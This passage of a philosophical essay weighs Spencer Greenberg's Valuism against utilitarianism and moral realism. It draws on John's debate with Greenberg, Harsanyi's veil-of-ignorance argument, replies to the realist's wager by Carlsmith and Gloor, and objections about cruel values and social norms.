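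In Clearer Thinking's 2025 debate, John defended the combination that Greenberg attacks, utilitarianism without objective morality. He rejects moral facts because he expects psychology to explain all our moral judgements without them, and because he has no idea how we could find out about them if they existed. When he says that utilitarianism is true, he means that it best expresses his own considered values and that he recommends it to others.

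He compared this with universal prescriptivism, the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that moral statements tell people what to do. John wants Greenberg to be a utilitarian because he himself likes utilitarianism, whether or not it suits Greenberg's values. He thought there was about a one in twenty chance that Greenberg would become a utilitarian after studying all his arguments.

John can therefore explain what "should" could mean, but he can't accuse people of a mistake if they consider his recommendation carefully and reject it. He accepts this, and doesn't expect everyone who thinks hard about ethics to become a utilitarian. He told Greenberg that the real argument for utilitarianism is "a philosophy PhD". His own conversion from conservative evangelical morality took ten years of working through theories and thought experiments, after which utilitarianism seemed to explain his intuitions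 most neatly.

John also pointed to the theory's track record. Bentham, John Stuart Mill and their allies wanted to abolish slavery, give women the vote and decriminalize homosexuality long before most people agreed. Some philosophers compare this to a scientific theory whose bold predictions came true. But for an anti-realist, there are no moral facts for the predictions to match, so the record can show only that utilitarians were early to reach some conclusions that many people later shared. That is modest evidence about where reflection tends to lead, and John noted that even Bentham and Mill disagreed about whether colonization had been good for the world.

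### Would people choose utilitarianism behind a veil of ignorance?

John's main argument for utilitarianism came from the economist John Harsanyi. In it, you choose the principles of a society without knowing who in it you will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. If the society has n members with welfare levels u₁ to uₙ, your expected welfare is the average, (u₁ + … + uₙ)/n. Someone who wants the highest expected welfare will therefore choose the society with the highest average. If the number of people is fixed, that society also has the highest total, so a utilitarian would make the same choice.

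If the number of people can vary, the argument supports John's own view less well. Compare 10 people with a welfare of 10 each and 100 people with a welfare of 2 each. Someone certain to be one of the inhabitants would choose the first society, but its total welfare is only 100, against 200 for the second. John believes in maximizing the total, and said he doubts that anybody accepts the average view. He could make the argument favor the total again by supposing that there are 100 possible people and that the chooser may never exist. Expected welfare is then 0.1 × 10 = 1 in the first society and 2 in the second. But this treats never existing as a welfare level of zero, which many philosophers dispute.

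Greenberg called it a nice argument but doubted two of its assumptions. The first is that the chooser should go by the average. In his better-known version of the veil, the philosopher John Rawls gives the chooser no probabilities at all, and concludes that they would pick the society whose worst-off member is best off. Greenberg found that conclusion baffling, since only an extremely cautious person would choose in that way. But he thought that Harsanyi also needs a further argument for preferring the average to the median or the minimum. These three made-up societies, each with three members, show how much depends on the choice:

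| Society | Welfare levels | Average | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 50, 120 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 20, 70, 75 | 55 | 70 | 20 |
| C | 40, 45, 50 | 45 | 45 | 40 |

Going by the average, the chooser would pick A. The median favours B, and the minimum favours C.

Greenberg also doubted the assumption that the chooser cares only about utility. Someone who also cared about truth might accept slightly less happiness for a society with fewer false beliefs. John granted both points. He said people with other values might reach an impartial theory about those values too, as long as they cared about them as states of the world. That condition would exclude some of Greenberg's values. Behind the veil he could choose a society in which people rarely lie, but his wish not to lie himself is about his own conduct.

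Greenberg then suggested a thicker veil that would also hide what the chooser is going to value, and John liked the idea. He thought he would choose a policy that gave everyone equal power to work out and pursue their own values, because extra power matters less to people who already have a lot of it. That policy is very different from maximizing happiness, and the society it would create sounds rather like one designed for Valuists.

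Even Harsanyi's version of the argument persuades only people who already want to be impartial. John acknowledged that nobody can prove utilitarianism and that the veil is just a natural way of spelling out what it means to treat everyone equally. An argument for utilitarianism that Greenberg offered, and attributed to Peter Singer, has the same limitation. The argument is that almost everyone knows their own suffering is bad, and a moral theory has to be impartial, so all suffering must be bad. A realist can say that morality requires impartiality, but for an anti-realist, impartiality is something people care about to different degrees, and a mother may care about it less than she cares about her daughter.

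### What does endorsement rest on?

Greenberg asked whether utilitarianism really described John's values. He said a true utilitarian would care no more about a loved one's happiness than about the same amount of happiness in an insect. John answered that three years earlier he would have embraced such conclusions, and might have said that people should donate their organs to maggots. He now thinks he was probably in bad faith.

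Careful reflection had led him to endorse utilitarianism, and he used to believe that he should do whatever he endorsed. He has come to doubt that belief. After his partner died in 2022, he found that he cared a great deal about pursuing what she had wanted to pursue, which didn't make much sense to him on utilitarian grounds. He still has a "hardcore utilitarian" side, but he also has other motivations, and he described the two as roommates who have to get along.

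John therefore accepts step 3 in his own case, but he still thinks that endorsing a principle differs from intrinsically valuing something. Greenberg asked what the endorsement is based on, and said he would understand what John meant if John claimed to have a proof. John didn't claim to have one. He said that people start from different moral axioms, and that anyone who dislikes an argument's conclusion can go back and reject a premise. He described endorsement as something like a "warm glow" that people feel when they consider a moral argument. He didn't know what the underlying process was, and allowed that it might turn out not to exist.

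This sounded to Greenberg like another intrinsic value. If endorsing utilitarianism meant believing the arguments for it were sound, finding a flaw in them would undermine the endorsement, but John didn't seem to be saying that his endorsement depended on the arguments. He conceded that the feeling of "yes, that's to be done" also accompanies his other motivations, so that feeling can't be what distinguishes endorsement.

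A more promising difference is that endorsement responds to arguments, while a mother's love for her daughter mostly doesn't. Greenberg's explanation is that an argument changes someone's mind about a case by showing them that their first reaction conflicted with something they already valued. That fits many cases, but perhaps not all. The college ethics course that changed John's mind had, he said, either shown him that he never held his old values or replaced them. If it replaced them, then by his old values he should never have taken it.

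Greenberg agreed that reflection can change people radically, and gave two explanations. Some values depend on beliefs about the world, so a person who values worshipping God will probably stop if they become convinced that God doesn't exist. Other values were never the person's own, as when people who have spent years doing what others wanted mistake other people's values for their own.

Neither explanation covers students who have their facts right, hold values of their own, and would still change those values after hearing a good argument. Valuism gives such students a reason to take the course only if they value something like truth or self-knowledge enough to risk changing their other values. People committed to accepting whatever conclusions they reach on reflection would take the course anyway.

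### Does Valuism tell people how to reflect?

John worried that Valuism was itself too prescriptive, because it tells people to look for their intrinsic values and follow them. People also have views about what kind of person to be and how to think about morality, and someone who considers all of this might decide, as John once did, to live by what they endorse. Greenberg replied that he is only offering a life philosophy that people can take or leave, though he admitted that this answer lets him off "a little too easily". He also suggested that such a person may have an intrinsic value of acting on what they rationally endorse.

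If people are free to adopt or reject Valuism, the same is true of utilitarianism. An anti-realist could say, "I value several things, but I have decided to live as a utilitarian, and I recommend it." That statement doesn't rely on an unexplained "should". Greenberg could ask what the decision is based on, or warn that it may end in burnout, but he would have no grounds for calling it incoherent. But this kind of utilitarian would have to stop telling other people that they are obliged to live as utilitarians too.

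By the end of the Clearer Thinking debate, the two men disagreed about little. Both deny objective moral truth, both think people are often wrong about their own values, and both care about happiness and about other things. Greenberg described himself as more utilitarian than the vast majority of people. They differ over what someone should do when a theory they endorse conflicts with what they love. Greenberg favors intrinsic values. John used to favor the theory, but he no longer treats it as decisive, and his attempt to reconcile his two sides looks a lot like a Valuist balancing several values. Greenberg's argument is stronger against the younger John, who put the theory above everything else.

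### Can anti-realists choose a moral goal?

In a series of EA Forum posts criticizing moral realism, Lukas Gloor (2020) leaves anti-realists more freedom than Greenberg's step 2 does. He denies that anything goes if realism is false. Anti-realists can still reason about ethics and set moral goals for themselves, which he thinks can feel more meaningful than goals imposed from outside. A person might then adopt the happiness of all conscious beings as their moral goal while openly valuing other things, though they would still have to decide how much of their life to give to that goal.

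Gloor shares Greenberg's concern that confusion about the status of morality can leave people with poorly grounded moral views, but he doubts that realism would help most of them. *Moral Anti-Realism*, which summarizes the series, presents confidence in a particular ethical theory as the main way to become confident in realism. On that view, effective altruists who are unsure which moral theory is right can't be confident that an objective moral truth exists, so they can't appeal to one to justify living as utilitarians.

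## What do moral realists object, and does Valuism permit bad values?

Greenberg's case against utilitarians depends on moral realism being false, as he and Ace concede. A utilitarian who is a moral realist can therefore agree with everything Greenberg says about human psychology and still feel obliged to put utility first.

The essays contain little argument against moral realism. Greenberg's view that every "should" needs a goal won't persuade realists, who think that "you shouldn't torture people" makes sense whatever anyone's goals are. When Greenberg discussed Valuism with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin set convinced realists aside because answering them "would be a huge conversation in itself". Setting them aside is reasonable for a philosophy aimed mainly at people who already doubt objective morality, but many of those people aren't sure that it doesn't exist.

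### Is it safer to act as if morality were objective?

Greenberg has heard people argue that even a tiny chance of objective moral truth should decide how we live. If no such truth exists, there is nothing we should do, so we lose nothing by acting as though it exists, and if it does exist, acting on it matters a great deal. The argument resembles Pascal's wager, in which a small chance that God exists is reason enough to live as a believer.

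In a footnote to the first essay, Greenberg and Ace reply that people do lose something. Even if there is nothing you objectively should do, you still value things such as your own happiness, and you would be sacrificing them for a truth you think probably doesn't exist.

A realist can answer that if nothing is objectively good, these losses, such as your lost happiness, are bad only from your own point of view. The realist may then say that no amount of such loss can outweigh a chance of something that really matters.

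In an EA Forum essay against what he calls the realist's wager, Joe Carlsmith tests this answer with an imaginary bet. An angel called Martha knows whether there are moral facts that go beyond the facts of the natural world. She will give you $100 if there are, and burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive if there aren't. If you think there is a 1 percent chance that such facts exist, and that nothing matters without them, then by the wager's reasoning you should accept, for an expected gain of 0.01 × $100 = $1. Carlsmith refuses, and hopes that the wager's supporters will reconsider when they see this implication.

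They could say they refuse because suffering might matter even in a purely natural world. But giving this possibility a small probability doesn't help much. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance to moral facts beyond nature, a 1 percent chance to things mattering without such facts, and an 89 percent chance to nothing mattering. Martha offers them two buttons. The red one saves one life if the extra facts exist, and the blue one saves ten lives if those facts don't exist. If they count only lives that matter, they will be indifferent, because 0.10 × 1 = 0.01 × 10. If the blue button saved nine lives, they would press the red one, choosing a 10 percent chance of saving one person over a 90 percent chance of saving nine.

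Carlsmith's main objection is that the wager unfairly excludes worlds without moral facts from the decision. He imagines a court that hears a representative from each possible world. The representative of the world without moral facts can't tell the judge that the burning shouldn't happen, only that the people there desperately want it not to. If the judge listens only to claims about what should happen, this testimony can't affect the ruling. Yet people can make decisions without such claims. Someone who finds a deer caught in barbed wire and wants it to go free can untangle it without first establishing that they should.

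Gloor (2020), in *Why the Irreducible Normativity Wager (Mostly) Fails*, similarly argues that the wager begs the question because it works only for people who already assume that objective reasons outweigh everything they care about. He finds no neutral scale for comparing objective reasons with what people care about. He makes an exception for people whose overriding personal goal is to follow objective reasons, and two effective altruists have told him they have this goal. In Greenberg's terms, they intrinsically value obeying the moral truth, so they might accept the wager even as Valuists.

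These replies partly support Greenberg's footnote. Without a neutral scale, the realist can't show that personal losses count for nothing, but Greenberg can't show how much they count either. The wager also gives no special support to utilitarianism. Carlsmith points out that if God exists and issues moral commands, those commands might matter even more than a secular moral truth would, so people who follow the highest stakes could end up practicing a religion.

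### What should someone who is 20 percent sure do?

Greenberg and Ace suggest that a person who sees a 20 percent chance that objective moral truth exists may want to combine what that truth would probably require with what their own values favor. They also say that even a convinced realist could use Valuism for choices that morality leaves open. Greenberg told Wiblin that he finds it "a little bit weird" when people live by utilitarianism while giving it only a 20 percent chance of being true.

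Acting on a 20 percent chance isn't always strange, since people buy smoke alarms against much smaller risks. It depends on the stakes, which are hard to compare without a common scale. Suppose you can spend Saturday with a friend or volunteering. By your own values, seeing the friend is better by 6 points. If utilitarianism is objectively true, volunteering is better by 10. If the two kinds of point count equally, seeing the friend comes out ahead, because 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and 0.2 × 10 = 2. If an objective point counts three times as much, volunteering comes out ahead by 6 to 4.8. Greenberg gives no exchange rate, so his advice rules out ignoring either side but often won't settle a real conflict between them.

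In *An Ontological Proof of Moral Realism*, Huemer (2013) defends a more modest argument related to the wager. The philosopher Michael Huemer starts from the principle that if knowing a claim is true would give you a reason to act, and knowing it is false would give you no reason not to, then having some evidence for it gives you a reason to act, though perhaps a very weak one. For example, a man who fires his gun at random in the woods has a reason to stop if there is any chance of hitting somebody. Huemer argues that the mere chance that torturing babies is objectively wrong likewise gives us a reason not to do it. He concludes that this reason is itself an objective moral one, and therefore that moral realism is true.

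An anti-realist can reject that last step by denying that Huemer's principle describes objective reasons. But his weaker point, that a possible duty can count for something without outweighing everything else, fits Greenberg's advice fairly well.

### Are some desires irrational whoever has them?

In *Debate*, the pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog argues against anti-realism in general rather than against Greenberg, but one of his arguments bears on any philosophy that starts from what a person values.

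Bentham's Bulldog argues that if all reasons depend on what people care about, then people who know the relevant facts can't be irrational in what they ultimately want. He imagines someone who wants to torture himself, knowing that he will get no joy from it, another who wants to eat a car, although the whole experience will be painful, and a third who starves to death in order to be thin, giving up a happy life. He thinks they all obviously have a reason to do something else. If so, some reasons don't depend on desires, and he thinks moral reasons soon follow. If I have a reason to prevent my own suffering regardless of what I want, then suffering seems to be bad, and that gives me a moral reason to prevent it.

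Greenberg can explain some of these cases by distinguishing wanting from valuing. The person who starves may want thinness more than anything else but, on reflection, value friends and health more. A Valuist could then say that she is destroying what she herself values. The hard case is a man who has reflected carefully, still values his own agony for its own sake, and has no other values that it would damage. A Valuist would advise him to find an effective way to produce it. Greenberg might be horrified and try to stop him, but he couldn't say that the man had made a mistake.

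Several people on the EA Forum accepted this kind of conclusion. One commenter argued that all reasons depend on goals, but that some goals, such as avoiding needless suffering, are so deep in human psychology that the reasons feel unconditional. Another said that a goal is just a fact about a person, so calling it irrational makes no more sense than calling a birthday irrational. These replies explain why the self-torturer seems irrational without supposing that he is. Real people who harm themselves usually have other values that the harm conflicts with, which makes it hard to imagine someone who has no such values.

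A realist commenter then asked whether what we should believe depends on our goals too. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2030, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, yet it seems reasonable to expect those first observed later to be green, but not to expect them to be grue. If nothing about our goals explains that difference, at least one "should" doesn't depend on goals. The anti-realist answered that "reasonable" means reasonable for someone who wants accurate beliefs. But someone who expects later emeralds to be grue also wants accurate beliefs, so this doesn't explain the difference. That is a problem for Greenberg's claim that every "should" needs a goal, although it doesn't prove that there are moral truths.

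Bentham's Bulldog ultimately relies on how things seem. If there appears to be a table in front of you, you should believe in it unless you have a reason to doubt it, and he thinks the same goes for the wrongness of torture. *Contra Bentham's Bulldog on Moral Realism* replies that moral intuitions have often been wrong and can't be tested. It considers realism plausible only if there is a God who could have given people accurate intuitions. The comparison with the table is weak here, because other people can touch the table, but nobody can independently check whether the self-torturer is irrational. Still, many people will find it easier to believe that he has a reason to stop than to accept any theory that denies it.

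### Why did Peter Singer change his view?

Greenberg gave up hedonic utilitarianism after he lost his belief in objective morality. The philosopher Peter Singer went in nearly the opposite direction. According to John in the Clearer Thinking debate, Singer was a preference utilitarian for much of his career, but arguments for moral realism helped make him a hedonic one. John warned that he might be "butchering" the argument.

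As John described it, Singer thinks evolution easily explains why we try to satisfy our preferences, but explains less well why we value happiness. Our concern for preferences may then be just a product of evolution, while our concern for happiness may be a response to a moral truth. John didn't find this convincing. Evolution also seems to explain well why animals like pleasure and avoid pain, since pain keeps them away from injury. Some realists answer that we can tell pain is bad by paying attention to how it feels, but John rejects that argument too.

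Whether or not Singer is right, his reasoning shows why a realist need not care much about the results of the Intrinsic Values Test. If people report that they value freedom or loyalty for its own sake, a realist can ask whether evolution or culture would have led them to report this even if freedom and loyalty had no value in themselves. Greenberg doesn't need to answer that question, because he is concerned with the fact that people do value these things.

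### Could a Valuist be cruel?

After Greenberg and Ace finished their series, the EA Forum commenter linengrass praised it but worried that a Valuist could be "a terrible person" who wants the world to suffer. Valuism's emphasis on effective methods would then make matters worse. Greenberg had answered other commenters a few hours earlier, but a mirror of the thread shows no reply to linengrass.

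The essays' partial answer is that almost everyone has some values that concern others. But someone can love his family and still value the suffering of his enemies, so this answer doesn't show that cruel values are rare.

Huemer discusses the case of Sadie, a sadist who would greatly enjoy torturing babies and refrains only because she thinks it is objectively wrong. He says that if it weren't wrong, her reason to torture them would come from her sadistic desires, not from the absence of a moral truth. Suppose Sadie now stops believing in objective morality and becomes a Valuist. She values her own pleasure, as nearly everyone does, and if she doesn't care about the babies at all, none of her values gives her a reason not to torture them.

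Reflection might help in less extreme cases. A man who wants to humiliate his rival may discover that he only wants respect, which he could get in better ways. But reflection could also reveal that someone has been kind only to win approval. Greenberg's test separates intrinsic from instrumental values, but it doesn't make the intrinsic ones good.

Greenberg can reply that Valuism is a way to live, not a theory of right and wrong. Advice on setting clear goals can also help burglars, and we don't usually consider that a flaw in the advice. Valuists who care about babies would also have good reason to stop Sadie by the most effective means available. Unlike a realist, they couldn't tell her that her values were mistaken, though hearing this might not persuade her.

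This reply doesn't settle whom Greenberg should encourage to become a Valuist. He wants less suffering, so his own values give him a reason not to recommend Valuism to Sadie. linengrass asked why anyone would say they were not a Valuist, since it seems odd to disown your intrinsic values. People who are ashamed of what they value have a good reason to say it.

### Would Valuism weaken useful social norms?

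linengrass also suggested that culture and imitation sometimes produce better results for society than individuals following their own values. Wiblin had raised a similar point, that copying other people often works because society has learned a generally good way to live. Greenberg's advice to drop any method that doesn't work for you may be enough for an individual, but a norm can be good for everyone together even though each person would do better by ignoring it.

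In a hypothetical village of 100 people, the custom is to save water during a drought. Each villager who follows it loses 2 points of welfare but gives everyone, themselves included, 0.1 points. If everyone follows it, each person gains 100 × 0.1 − 2 = 8 points. A villager who stops gains 1.9 points, while the other 99 lose 9.9 in total. Stopping therefore serves the values of anyone who cares only about welfare and values other people's welfare less than about a fifth as much as their own. If everyone reasons this way, they all lose the 8 points. Caring somewhat about others isn't enough to prevent this, but valuing fairness for its own sake might be.

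Conformity can also do great harm. In the same interview, Greenberg described how well-meaning groups go wrong when members hide their doubts to fit in, come to see outsiders as bad, and then avoid evidence that the outsiders are right. People who know what they value might notice sooner that their group is damaging it. Nobody knows which effect would be larger if Valuism spread. Greenberg told Wiblin that he knew of no studies even on the simpler question of whether living by your own values makes you more motivated.
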